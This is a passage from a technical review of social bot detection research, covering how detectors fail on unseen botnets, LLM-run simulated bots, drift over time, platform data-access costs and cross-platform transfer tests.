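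Two methods that compare accounts with each other did much better. One of them, which the same researchers had developed earlier, writes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for long strings that many accounts share. It caught 97% of the Rome bots and wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine users. Methods like this need no labelled bots, so no type can be missing from their training data. But half of the accounts in each test belonged to a single botnet, which made shared behaviour easier to find than it would be with a few hundred bots among millions of users.

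### Leaving one botnet out

Three groups of bots are too few to show how often this failure occurs. For *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) collected more than 20 classes of Twitter bot, with over 1.5 million accounts in total. Some classes were single botnets, such as the Star Wars bots, which tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. Others were mixtures, such as the accounts that had approached a honeypot. The human accounts came from a crawl that started with one real user, moved to the people that user followed, then to the people they followed, and so on for up to four steps.

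The detectors used 30 features of an account's profile and tweets, such as its follower count, the number of links it posted and how much its tweets differed from one another. The dataset had about 105,000 bots and as many humans, split 70% for training and 30% for testing, and the best detector was 97.8% accurate. Three huge classes supplied 90,000 of the bots, so this score depends mostly on them. With 500 bots from each of the larger classes, accuracy was 93.9%.

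Echeverría and colleagues then ran a "leave one botnet out" (LOBO) test, in which they removed one class from the training data, retrained the detector and tested it on the removed class. They repeated this 100 times for each class, with new random samples.

On average, the detector caught 57.5% of the bots in a class it had never seen. The rate ranged from 0.7% to 98.1% across classes and was below 3% for three of them. The average is better than random guessing, which would have to flag 57.5% of humans to catch the same share of bots. The detector flagged about 1% of humans on the larger dataset. Echeverría and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they describe a similar average from another run as almost as bad as random, although that description is about right for the three worst classes.

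The average is probably a little too high, because two of the classes overlap. Both consist of purchased fake followers, and the detector caught 87% of one and 89% of the other. One has 721 accounts, exactly the total of the three batches of fake followers that Echeverría and colleagues also list separately (624, 64 and 33). Cresci and colleagues had built their fake-follower dataset by merging purchases from the same three sellers. The larger class therefore seems to contain the smaller one, so about half of the supposedly unseen accounts would still have been in the training data under another class name. Without these two classes, the average falls to 52%.

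The Bursty botnet was the easiest class to catch. Its accounts followed nobody, had no followers, and tweeted a few spam links right after they were created, then stopped. Few people use Twitter this way, so a detector trained on other classes could still recognise these bots as abnormal. When Echeverría and colleagues plotted accounts by similarity, the Bursty and Star Wars bots formed their own clusters, while the honeypot bots were mixed in with the human accounts.

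The hardest class, at 0.7%, was one group of social spambots. The paper calls them the Rome retweeters, but the group's 3,320 accounts match the app promoters, of whom Cresci and colleagues had found 3,457. Those accounts posted mostly harmless tweets and occasionally urged someone to buy the app.

A class of bot that is hard to detect when it is missing from the training data can still be easy to learn once examples are added. Echeverría and colleagues added a few bots from the missing class to the training data and measured the percentage of the remaining bots in that class that the detector caught. The first column differs slightly from the figures above because it comes from a separate run.

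| Missing class | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| App promoters | 0.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Job-offer spammers | 4.0 | 85.3 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| Older link spammers | 1.7 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
| Honeypot bots | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 84.3 |

Eight examples were enough to find most of the app promoters, presumably because one operator ran them all the same way. For the honeypot bots, 256 examples raised the share caught by only four percentage points. These bots probably had many operators, so an example of one reveals little about the rest.

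This is encouraging for anyone who has already found part of a new botnet. But someone still has to find the first eight bots, and the app promoters were the kind that Twitter and most of the human judges had missed.

### One classifier for each type of bot

The developers of Botometer responded to these results with a new design. Conventional detectors put all bots in one class, so the features that identify the most numerous types outweigh the rest. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) found that different features distinguished different types. The most useful feature was the ratio of accounts followed to followers for fake followers, the emotional tone of tweets for social spambots, and the use of adjectives for older spam bots. Human accounts varied much less than bots from one dataset to the next.

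Their system works in four steps:

1. Sort the training bots into types: simple bots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and others.
2. Train a general classifier on all the bots and all the humans, as the old Botometer did.
3. Train a specialist for each type, using the bots of that type and an equal number of humans drawn from all the datasets.
4. Give a new account to every classifier and use the score of the most confident one.

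In the last step, the system compares each specialist's bot score with 1 − *s*₀, where *s*₀ is the general classifier's bot score and 1 − *s*₀ is its confidence that the account is human. If 1 − *s*₀ is the highest value, the system selects *s*₀. Otherwise, it selects the highest specialist score. It then calibrates the selected score to produce the result.

Suppose the general classifier gives one of the Rome retweeters a score of 0.30, the political specialist gives it 0.85 and the other specialists give it less than 0.30. The general classifier's confidence that the account is human is 0.70. The political specialist's score is higher than that, so the account scores 0.85. If the political specialist had given it only 0.60, which is lower than 0.70, the account would have scored 0.30. The old Botometer would have returned 0.30 in both cases.

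Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues tested the ensemble on six datasets left out of training. Average recall rose from 42% with the old version to 84% with the ensemble, precision from 52% to 64%, and F1 from 47% to 73%. On accounts from familiar datasets, the ensemble's AUC was 0.96, about the same as the old version's 0.97.

The gain in F1 was much smaller, from 73% to 77%, when the researchers pooled the held-out accounts into one test set. The six-dataset average gives a dataset with 27 bots the same weight as one with 7,102. Two of the six also shared bots with the training data, although the ensemble still had F1 scores of 84% and 80% on those two after the researchers removed the shared bots from training. About three quarters of the bots in the pooled set promoted stocks, a type for which the ensemble had no specialist at that point, so the pooled result is the better guide to how well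 it handles a new type.

On that pooled set, recall rose from 77% to 86% while precision stayed at 70%. Given the numbers of bots and humans, the share of humans wrongly flagged rose from roughly 35% to 39%. Some increase is expected, because each added specialist gives a human account another chance to get a high score.

The ensemble also needed fewer new labels than the old Botometer. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues held out varol-icwsm, a hand-labelled dataset, then added its accounts to the training data 50 at a time, up to 800. The ensemble only had to train one new specialist on them. The old Botometer had to retrain on them together with more than 67,000 other accounts, so the new ones had little influence and its F1 rose more slowly. Varol-icwsm is a mixture of bots, so learning to detect them probably takes far more labels than learning to detect a single botnet such as the app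 promoters.

Taking the highest score helps detect an unfamiliar bot only if the bot resembles at least one known type. Otherwise, every specialist classifier gives it a low score, and the result depends on the general classifier, as before. The ensemble became version 4 of Botometer in 2020. In 2023, Botometer, presumably in this version, detected almost none of the fox8 bots.

### When two datasets share a type

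An ensemble of specialists assumes that bots of the same type resemble each other. But researchers usually name a type after the bots' purpose, while detectors work from the bots' behavior. The dataset from Cresci and colleagues had two groups of bots that spammed job offers. One group had posted about 13,400 tweets per account and the other about 118.

The LOBO experiments included both groups in a run with classes of unequal size. The column headings for those results appear to be misplaced, but only one reading fits the rest of the paper. On that reading, the detector caught 93% of the first group when its training data included the second, but only 2% of the second when its training data included the first. Nearly 200 job-offer spammers from a different dataset were almost no help in finding the second group, whereas in the balanced dataset, eight bots from the second group's own dataset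 were enough to catch 85% of it.

So it is often unclear whether a detector has seen a given type of bot. Spam bots, for example, differ enough between collections that decision trees trained by Hays and colleagues could usually identify which of seven collections a bot came from. A specialist trained on one collection of spammers may learn the habits of one operator, and adding specialists for more types won't fix that. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues themselves warn that results on new data depend heavily on the choice of datasets, and that it is easy to pick examples that make any method look bad.

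### LLM-driven bots

Most training data lacks LLM-driven bots. Yang and Menczer note that before fox8, research on bots with machine-written tweets relied largely on a dataset of 23 self-declared bot accounts. Some used GPT-2, and others used methods as simple as Markov chains, which pick each word from the few before it.

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) generated their own bot data to build a dataset called BotSim-24. They collected a year of posts and comments by 1,907 people from six news forums on Reddit, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, run 1,000 invented accounts in a copy of those forums. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics while also discussing other news. At each step, the model received a bot's persona, its past posts, relevant news and the current discussion, and chose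 whether to post, comment or keep browsing. To disguise the bots' activity, the researchers based figures such as posting frequency on those of real users.

Detectors performed poorly on these bots even after training on them. A RoBERTa detector that combined text with metadata had an accuracy of 85.1% on TwiBot-20 and 67.6% on BotSim-24, where labelling every account human would give 65.6%. This problem differs from a bot type missing from the training data, because the detector had hundreds of examples and still learned very little from them.

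Prompted models don't need a training set of bots, but they may still miss unfamiliar types because their accuracy can depend on the examples in the prompt. Given only the text, GPT-4-turbo classified 39% of accounts correctly with no examples and 71% with five.

BotRGCN, which uses links between accounts, reached 89.9%, but a flaw in the simulation helped it. Qiao and colleagues collected all the human comments before the bots existed, so no human in BotSim-24 ever replies to a bot, and any account that gets a reply from a human must be human. Real people do reply to bots, and dozens had tried to start conversations with the Rome retweeters. When the researchers reversed the direction of some links at random, BotRGCN's performance fell at first and then recovered as they reversed more, which fits their explanation that it had relied on the missing replies.

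### What TRACE-Bot was trained on

TRACE-Bot, by Wang and colleagues, seems to have solved the problem. It uses GPT-2 to turn an account's profile text into a vector. A small neural network processes the account's profile settings and counts, how repetitive its sequence of posts, replies and retweets is, and the scores that two AI-text detectors give its tweets. A classifier then combines the two outputs. Wang and colleagues compared TRACE-Bot with earlier detectors, including LMBot, on Fox8-23 and BotSim-24.

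| Detector | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| LMBot | 0.897 | 0.485 |
| TRACE-Bot | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| TRACE-Bot, profile data only | 0.985 | 0.990 |

Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random, with 60% of the accounts for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so TRACE-Bot had trained on bots from the same botnet as the ones in each test. No result in the paper comes from training on one dataset and testing on the other. The first two rows therefore do not show that TRACE-Bot can detect a new type of bot that LMBot misses.

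The paper does not state outright that LMBot was retrained on each dataset too, though its 0.897 on Fox8-23 would be surprising otherwise. If it was, the 0.485 means that LMBot learned nothing useful from BotSim-24, as the RoBERTa detector nearly did. If it wasn't, the bots were new to LMBot, but so was the platform, since Fox8-23 comes from Twitter and BotSim-24 from Reddit. (Wang and colleagues describe both as Twitter data and swap the numbers of humans and bots in BotSim-24.)

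BotRGCN's results are another reason not to rely on LMBot's score. In the same comparison, the best of three versions of BotRGCN had an accuracy of 0.69 on BotSim-24, while Qiao and colleagues reported 0.90. Different proportions of bots in the test sets may explain some of the difference, but the performance of older detectors evidently depends heavily on who sets them up.

With profile data alone (the last row of the table), TRACE-Bot did as well on Fox8-23 as the full system and slightly better on BotSim-24. With tweet data alone, its accuracy on BotSim-24 was only 0.795. So the high scores don't come from recognising how a language model writes posts. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the usernames and descriptions in BotSim-24, and the simulation filled in other details at random, so TRACE-Bot may have learned how this particular simulation generates profiles.

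### What a simulated botnet can show

Simulations are valuable because researchers know for certain which accounts are bots. They can also show that bots can pass as people. If a cheap model from 2024 could produce accounts that a trained RoBERTa detector could barely distinguish from real people's, a real operator could have done the same.

A detector's success on simulated bots is weaker evidence, because it may depend on artifacts of the simulation, such as the missing replies. BotSim-24 also cannot show how common such bots are or how real users would react to them. Real operators may be more careless than the researchers were, as the fox8 operator was in letting ChatGPT's refusals go out as tweets.

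BotSim-24 also has only one operator, since the same program and language model produced all 1,000 bots. In a leave-one-botnet-out test, they would count as a single class, like the app promoters. A fairer test of TRACE-Bot would be to rerun the simulation with a different language model, different prompts and a different way of inventing profiles, and use the new bots only for testing.

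## Accuracy on later data

A detector can lose accuracy even if no new botnet appears, because the same features can become stronger or weaker evidence that an account is a bot. The first section defined this as concept drift, a change over time in P(*y* | *x*), the probability that an account with features *x* is a bot. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any change over time in the joint distribution of features and labels, which would include a new botnet or a rise in the share of bots. The narrower definition is more useful here because it covers only cases where old labels are misleading, not just incomplete.

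### A random split and a split by date

Suppose researchers have labelled 200 accounts from 2022 and 200 from 2024, and half of each set are bots. Their detector uses one feature, whether an account's writing is clumsy, casual or polished. Between the two years, the bots' operators and some ordinary people start using a language model.

| Writing | Bots, 2022 | Humans, 2022 | Bots, 2024 | Humans, 2024 |
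|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Casual | 10 | 80 | 10 | 60 |
| Polished | 0 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

In 2022, every account with polished writing belongs to a person. In 2024, 90 of the 120 accounts with polished writing are bots, so P(bot | polished) rises from 0 to 0.75.

A detector trained on the 2022 accounts learns to label clumsy writers as bots and everyone else as human. When the data is split by date, it correctly classifies 90% of the accounts from 2022 but only 45% of those from 2024, where it misses every bot.

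Under a random split, the researchers mix all 400 accounts, train on half and test on the other half. The training half contains about 45 of the polished bots from 2024, so the detector learns that polished writing suggests a bot. It classifies about 80% of the test accounts correctly. This is a fair estimate of its accuracy on other accounts from the same two years, but nobody running a detector in 2023 could have trained it on accounts from 2024.

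A split by date only works if the data covers enough time. The accounts in TwiBot-20 were all collected in the same three months, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift however researchers divide it. Sorting the accounts by creation date would not help, because it would only compare old and new accounts as they looked in those three months.

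The effect of time has been tested more cleanly in rumour detection, a related task, than in bot detection. *It's about Time* (2023) compared random and chronological splits of four standard rumour benchmarks in English and Chinese. Performance was substantially worse with the chronological splits, although the data and labels were the same. The drop may be smaller for bots, because rumours, unlike an account's habits, are tied to particular events.

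### What changes with time

The topics and tone of bots' posts change over time. In *MGDIL*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that bots in the cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 datasets posted mostly about lifestyle, entertainment and culture, in a calm tone. The fox8 bots of 2023 posted mostly about cryptocurrency, politics and technology, and were more aggressive. The researchers warn that these differences between datasets may not reflect real trends.

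The models that write the posts change too, and the AI-text detectors described earlier did worse on some generators than on others.

Platforms change the data they share with outsiders. Ferrara cites a 2017 study in which Twitter's limits on data requests made some detection features less accurate. *Social Bots* (2023) reports that the move from version 1 to version 2 of Twitter's data interface also strongly affected detection methods. The accounts may not have changed, so this is a problem of missing or altered features, not concept drift.

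The verified badge is a clear case of concept drift. In 2020, TwiBot-20 could reasonably treat every verified account as human. By December 2025, anyone on X could pay for the badge without a meaningful identity check, according to the European Commission decision described in SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The feature still has the same name and the same two values, so a detector trained on old data will run without an error but still treat the badge as reliable evidence that an account is human.

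AI-written text also becomes weaker evidence of automation as more people post it, even if a detector identifies such text perfectly. When Yang and Menczer searched for ChatGPT's stock phrase, most of the accounts they checked probably belonged to people.

### Thirteen older datasets and two newer ones

MGDIL is a detector designed to keep its accuracy on later data. Qiao and colleagues gathered 15 Twitter datasets, trained on the 13 released between 2015 and 2019, and tested on TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. They removed accounts that appeared in more than one dataset and discarded enough bots to balance the classes, which left 29,478 humans and 29,480 bots for training.

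The detector uses the fixed text format described in the section on how language models classify accounts. The text contains 39 profile features, such as the follower count and the share of digits in the username, and a summary of the account's posts, with one to three categories for each property, such as theme or style. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 turns this text into a vector, which a small network converts into another vector, *h*ᵢ.

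Training minimises the sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*cls + 0.2 *L*adv + 0.2 *L*con

*L*cls is the usual cross-entropy penalty for giving the correct label, bot or human, a low probability.

*L*adv is the domain-adversarial loss. It uses an extra classifier that tries to work out from *h*ᵢ which period an account's dataset came from: 2015 to 2017, 2018, or 2019. If *d*ᵢ is the true period and *N* the number of accounts,

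*L*adv = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*d*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

An account adds 0.11 to this sum before averaging when the period classifier gives the right period a probability of 0.9, and log 3, or 1.10, when the classifier can only guess among the three periods. Training adjusts the period classifier to make the loss smaller. But a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the language model, so the language model's weights change to make the loss larger. This pushes the language model towards vectors that help to separate bots from humans but reveal little about when the data was collected.

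Qiao and colleagues used periods instead of individual datasets because some datasets were too small for stable training. Hiding the individual dataset would also have hidden the label when a dataset contains only bots or only humans. But the loss does not hide differences between datasets from the same period. A collection of celebrities and a collection of pornography bots both date from 2019, so the detector can learn whatever separates those two groups.

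*L*con, the contrastive loss, pulls together accounts that have the same label but come from different periods. Another small network turns each *h*ᵢ into a vector *u*ᵢ of length 1, so that *u*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ measures how similar two accounts are. For account *i*, let *P*(*i*) be the accounts with the same label from other periods, and *N*(*i*) the accounts with the opposite label. The loss for account *i* is

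−(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [ exp(*u*ᵢ·*u*ₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(*u*ᵢ·*u*ₐ/τ) ]

where *p* runs over *P*(*i*), *a* runs over both sets, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. *L*con is the average over all accounts that have at least one match in *P*(*i*).

When a bot from 2015 is compared with one bot from 2019 and one human, with τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.26 if its similarity is 0.8 to the other bot and 0.2 to the human. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 1.46.

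The table gives accuracy in per cent. The top row is calculated from the numbers of bots and humans left in each test set after duplicates were removed.

| Detector | Training data | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every account a bot | None | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, prompted | None | 47.5 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | None | 57.4 | 80.0 |
| Random forest | 13 datasets | 60.4 | 24.9 |
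| BotRGCN | cresci-2015 | 60.1 | Not tested |
| RoBERTa with metadata | cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 | 68.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary fine-tuning | 13 datasets | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| MGDIL, profiles only | 13 datasets | 79.8 | 90.5 |
| MGDIL, profiles and summaries | 13 datasets | 79.8 | 96.4 |

MGDIL has the highest accuracy on both test sets, but part of its lead over RoBERTa and BotRGCN could come from having far more training accounts. RoBERTa trained on two datasets because only those two had posts, and BotRGCN trained on one because only that one had follower links.

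The prompted models' results can't show whether detectors lose accuracy on later data, because these models were not trained on the older datasets. DeepSeek's macro-F1 on TwiBot-20 was 38.5%, close to the 36.7% that comes from labelling every account a bot, so it must have labelled nearly all of them bots.

### What each part of MGDIL adds

Qiao and colleagues retrained the detector without one or both of the extra losses.

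| Version | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Full MGDIL | 79.8 | 96.4 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 79.3 | 95.9 |
| Without the adversarial loss | 78.9 | 95.1 |
| Without either | 77.1 | 93.7 |

The two losses together add 2.7 points on Fox8-23 and 2.8 on TwiBot-20. They also make training more stable. Without them, accuracy on TwiBot-20 had a standard deviation of 2.1 points over five runs, compared with 0.2 for the full version. Dropping only one of them lowers the score by at most 1.3 points, which random variation between runs could explain.

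The two extra losses do not account for most of MGDIL's 20-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning on Fox8-23. Qiao and colleagues say ordinary fine-tuning used the same settings as MGDIL but without these losses. Yet it scored 75.9%, while MGDIL with the losses removed scored 93.7%. The standard deviation for ordinary fine-tuning was 20 points, so a few failed runs may have lowered its average. On TwiBot-20, where its results were steadier, it scored almost the same as MGDIL without the losses.

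The summaries made no difference on TwiBot-20 but added six points on Fox8-23. They worked better than the raw posts, and adding the raw posts sometimes gave worse results than using profiles alone. Qiao and colleagues think this is because long posting histories contain a lot of irrelevant material.

Part of the gain on Fox8-23 may have come from the presence of summaries rather than their content. In the training data, 9,261 bots had posts to summarise but only 1,950 humans did, because the cresci-2017 data had no human posts. An account with a summary was therefore a bot 83% of the time, whatever the summary contained. All the accounts in Fox8-23 have posts, and 80% of those in the test are bots. MGDIL's accuracy and macro-F1 imply that with profiles alone, nearly all its errors on Fox8-23 were missed bots. With summaries, it missed very few bots but wrongly flagged roughly one human in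 seven. This would be expected if MGDIL had learned to associate having a summary with being a bot, although the adversarial loss should have discouraged this, since only the earliest period had summaries.

### Does the experiment measure time?

MGDIL did much better on Fox8-23, whose bots date from 2023, than on TwiBot-20, which is only about a year newer than the latest training data. If the time gap were the main cause of errors, MGDIL should have done better on TwiBot-20. The two test sets also differ from the training data in their bots, collection methods and labelling rules.

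The verified badge probably explains much of MGDIL's result on TwiBot-20. MGDIL's accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it caught almost every bot and wrongly flagged nearly half of the humans. The rule from the section on benchmarks, which labels every unverified account a bot, makes the same kind of error and is more accurate than MGDIL, at 82%. Qiao and colleagues removed duplicates, which might lower the rule's accuracy slightly, but not below 81%. MGDIL receives the badge as an input, and celebrities and verified users make up more than a quarter of its human training accounts. This doesn't prove that MGDIL relies on the badge, but a detector that did would get very similar scores.

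The badge also exposes a weakness in domain-adversarial training, which removes features that differ between the training periods. A badge that indicated a human in 2015, 2018 and 2019 would look like the stable evidence the method is designed to keep, but it would fail once X started selling it.

The human accounts in Fox8-23 come in equal numbers from four older datasets, three of which (botometer-feedback, gilani-17 and midterm-2018) are among MGDIL's 13 training datasets. If duplicates were not removed, three quarters of the human test accounts could have been in the training data.

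Qiao and colleagues' counts show that they dealt with this. They list 1,140 humans in the original Fox8-23 and 285 after filtering, exactly the number that would remain without the three shared datasets. These 285 must then come from varol-icwsm, which Varol, Ferrara and colleagues built in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) from accounts active in late 2015. Nearly three quarters of MGDIL's training accounts are in datasets released in 2018 or 2019. The test therefore compares bots from 2023 with human accounts that are mostly older than the training data, and any difference between Twitter in 2015 and 2023 could help to tell them apart. The test also doesn't measure how often MGDIL would wrongly flag people posting in 2023.

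According to the paper's list of settings, Qiao and colleagues also used test data to choose which version of the trained model to keep. They set aside 20% of it for validation and compared the versions' accuracy on that portion. Someone using the detector on next year's accounts would have no labels for those accounts to make this choice. This favours MGDIL, though the effect may be small because training lasted only five rounds.

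Detectors fail on datasets they weren't trained on, even when the training data covers the right years. Hays and colleagues trained on nine datasets that included both older and newer accounts, but balanced accuracy on gilani-2017 was only 0.52. Differences between datasets can therefore cause drops as large as those usually attributed to time. In 2020, Cresci proposed testing detectors along two separate axes, bot type and time. Testing on TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23 changes both at once.

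### An older experiment, and the missing one

Varol and colleagues came somewhat closer to isolating the effect of time. They trained a detector on accounts that Lee and colleagues had caught with honeypots in 2009 and 2010, then tested it on about 3,000 accounts from late 2015 that four volunteers had labelled.

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot accounts | Honeypot accounts | 0.95 |
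| Honeypot accounts | Newer accounts | 0.85 |
| Newer accounts | Newer accounts | 0.89 |
| Both | Both | 0.94 |

The detector's score fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on accounts five years newer, and roughly four of those ten points may be due to its old training data. A detector trained on the newer accounts scored only 0.89 on them, so the other six or so points may come from the newer accounts being harder to classify, or from unreliable labels, since the volunteers agreed with each other only 75% of the time. The four-point estimate is rough because the newer training set was about a tenth of the size of the old one.

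The sampling also made the newer accounts harder to classify. Varol and colleagues picked 300 accounts from each tenth of the detector's score range, so accounts with scores near the middle were far more common in the test than on Twitter. After they weighted the results to match Twitter's active users, the old detector's accuracy was 86%.

Humans in both sets mostly scored around 0.1. Bots scored around 0.9 in the honeypot data but around 0.6 in the newer data. The newer bots may have become better at passing for people, or volunteers may pick out different accounts from those a honeypot attracts.

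A proper test of whether time reduces accuracy would sample accounts from one platform every year and label them all by the same procedure. It would then train a detector on each year's accounts and test it on every other year's. If accuracy fell further as the gap between the years grew, time would be the likely cause. Training and testing on separate samples from the same year would show how much accuracy falls without any gap. No published study appears to have done this for bots.

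Two long-running studies of Twitter had some of the data needed to test detectors on later years. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) followed bots that pushed fake topics into Turkey's trending list and then deleted their tweets. It identified 195,116 bots from the deleted tweets and another 17,800 from 2022 by a different method. The share of fake trends began to fall in May 2020 and again in November 2021, and each time rose steadily after about six months. The study tracks the bots' activity and suspensions, but does not test how well a detector from one year works in the next. Its labels also depend on a single tactic, so any bot that gave up the tactic would disappear from the data.

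*Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (2020) mapped groups of linked bots from 2016 to 2018. One large group almost vanished within a year, another first appeared in 2017 and kept growing, and others stayed active throughout. Much of the apparent drift may therefore be new botnets replacing old ones, which is the failure described in the previous section.

Old datasets are hard to reuse for this purpose. Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share only account numbers and labels, so anyone else had to collect the profiles and posts again. By then the accounts may have changed, and *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) concludes that the old labels no longer fully apply to the new data. Many accounts will also have disappeared. Only 59% of the 195,116 Turkish bots were still on Twitter when the researchers checked. The suspended bots were probably easier to detect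 than the rest, so a re-collected dataset may be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to drift.

### Retraining after the loss of free data

The usual remedy for drift is to keep retraining on recent accounts. In the experiment by Varol and colleagues, adding the newer accounts to the training data brought the AUC on the combined data to 0.94. *LGB* (2024) took a detector trained on TwiBot-20 and trained it further on small samples from TwiBot-22. Accuracy on TwiBot-22 kept rising as the samples grew, without levelling off. TwiBot-22 also has its own labelling method, so some of this improvement may have come from the detector learning that method.

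Retraining requires current data, which academics could get for free for most of Twitter's history. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that the company's academic interface, which could search the full archive, gave almost complete samples of the tweets on a given subject. Twitter withdrew free access in 2023. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a million tweets a month now cost $5,000, and the company threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already had. The review adds that without current data, nobody can reliably verify how well a detector performs on the platform.

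Botometer fetched an account's latest data from Twitter and scored it immediately. Its successor, Botometer X, looks up stored scores instead. OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, the developers' notes, says the tool is in "archival mode", with scores based on data from before June 2023. An account created after that has no stored score, and one that has since changed owners keeps its old score. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* says that users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves. This makes the inputs current but leaves the training data old, and even the live version had detected almost none of the fox8 bots.

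Researchers can still buy data from X. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reported that the company began charging by use in February 2026 and kept free access only for apps it considers a public good. The change replaced flat plans that cost $200 and $5,000, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). X says it now charges half a cent per post and one cent per user profile.

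At those prices, 10,000 profiles cost $100, and 200 posts from each account cost another $10,000. Small projects have become much cheaper, but a million posts still cost $5,000, the price that put them out of reach for most universities in 2023. Detectors that rely on metadata therefore cost less to use than those that read posts, and graph detectors cost the most. Fetching the 552 extra accounts in Cai and colleagues' example, with 200 posts each, would cost over $550.

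Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers another route by requiring very large platforms to give researchers access to data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who considered this helpful but not a perfect solution. Access to X's data has been difficult despite the requirement. The European Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly because researchers could no longer get its data independently and the procedures for requesting it were full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

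On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026), so the deadline falls in mid-January 2027. The same duty now applies to Reddit, which the Commission added to its list of very large platforms in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

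Researchers outside the EU have less to rely on. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a "post-API" environment in Britain, where demand for independent evidence is growing while data becomes harder to obtain. Even where access improves, the accounts will come without labels, and someone will still have to decide every year which are bots.

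## Accuracy on other platforms and in other languages

The tests in the last two sections varied the date or the kind of bot, but almost all the accounts came from Twitter. Moving a detector to Reddit, Telegram or Mastodon changes more, because each platform records different account data and has its own customs about bots.

### What changes between platforms

Some of the data a detector uses may be entirely unavailable on another platform. Reddit does not reveal who follows an account, so a graph detector such as BotRGCN would have no follower links to use. Ng and Carley (2024), in *Assembling a multi-platform ensemble social bot detector*, gathered accounts from three platforms but had no screen names from Reddit and no posts from Instagram. *Social Media Data Toolkit* (2026) describes Botometer as usable only on Twitter data because its features are specific to that platform.

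Other evidence has the same name on a new platform but means something different. The *Bot Into The Fediverse Dataset* (2025), a collection of Mastodon accounts, stores the average number of boosts (Mastodon's version of retweets) as "avg_retweet_count". A detector trained on Twitter would process these numbers without an error. But if Mastodon posts typically get fewer boosts than tweets get retweets, a cut-off learned on Twitter would be wrong on Mastodon.

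Post length also differs between platforms, and longer posts are easier to classify. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest this is why their RoBERTa classifier had a higher AUC on Reddit messages (0.980) than on Telegram messages (0.954), which are usually shorter. However, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also do better on longer posts, yet both did slightly better on Telegram, so length can't be the only difference that affects accuracy.

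Reddit's bots also behave differently from the bots in most Twitter datasets. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,389 bots, identified by Reddit users, into 18 types, including moderators, utilities and bots devoted to gaming or politics. Some bots reply only when a user types a command, so a detector that looks for a regular posting schedule might miss them.

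Reddit users have written guidelines for bots, called "Bottiquette", and often rate bots by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". Sun and colleagues took their list of bots from sites that count these votes. They warn that it probably leaves out many covert bots, whose accounts may be deleted before they collect the ten votes needed for inclusion. Reddit datasets built this way contain mostly bots that people have openly recognised, whereas many Twitter datasets contain fake followers or political accounts posing as people. A difference in accuracy between the two platforms may therefore come from the different kinds of bot in their datasets.

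### Three tests called cross-platform

Researchers use "cross-platform" for three different tests:

- In a pooled test, the detector trains on accounts from several platforms, and the test accounts come from the same platforms.
- In a retraining test, researchers use one design on several platforms but train a separate detector for each.
- In a transfer test, the test accounts come from a platform that was absent from the training data.

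Only a transfer test measures how well a detector works on a platform with no labelled accounts. Suppose that on X, 90% of bots and 10% of humans have usernames ending in digits, and no profile contains the word "bot". On Mastodon, 10% of both groups have such usernames, but 90% of bots and no humans have "bot" in their profiles.

A pooled detector can flag accounts with either sign, so its balanced accuracy is about 90% on both platforms. Detectors retrained for each platform score 90% on X and 95% on Mastodon. But a detector trained on X and tested on Mastodon relies on digits alone and scores 50%, no better than guessing. Detectors can therefore do well in the pooled and retraining tests even if nothing learned on one platform works on the other.

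### BotBuster and the ensemble that followed

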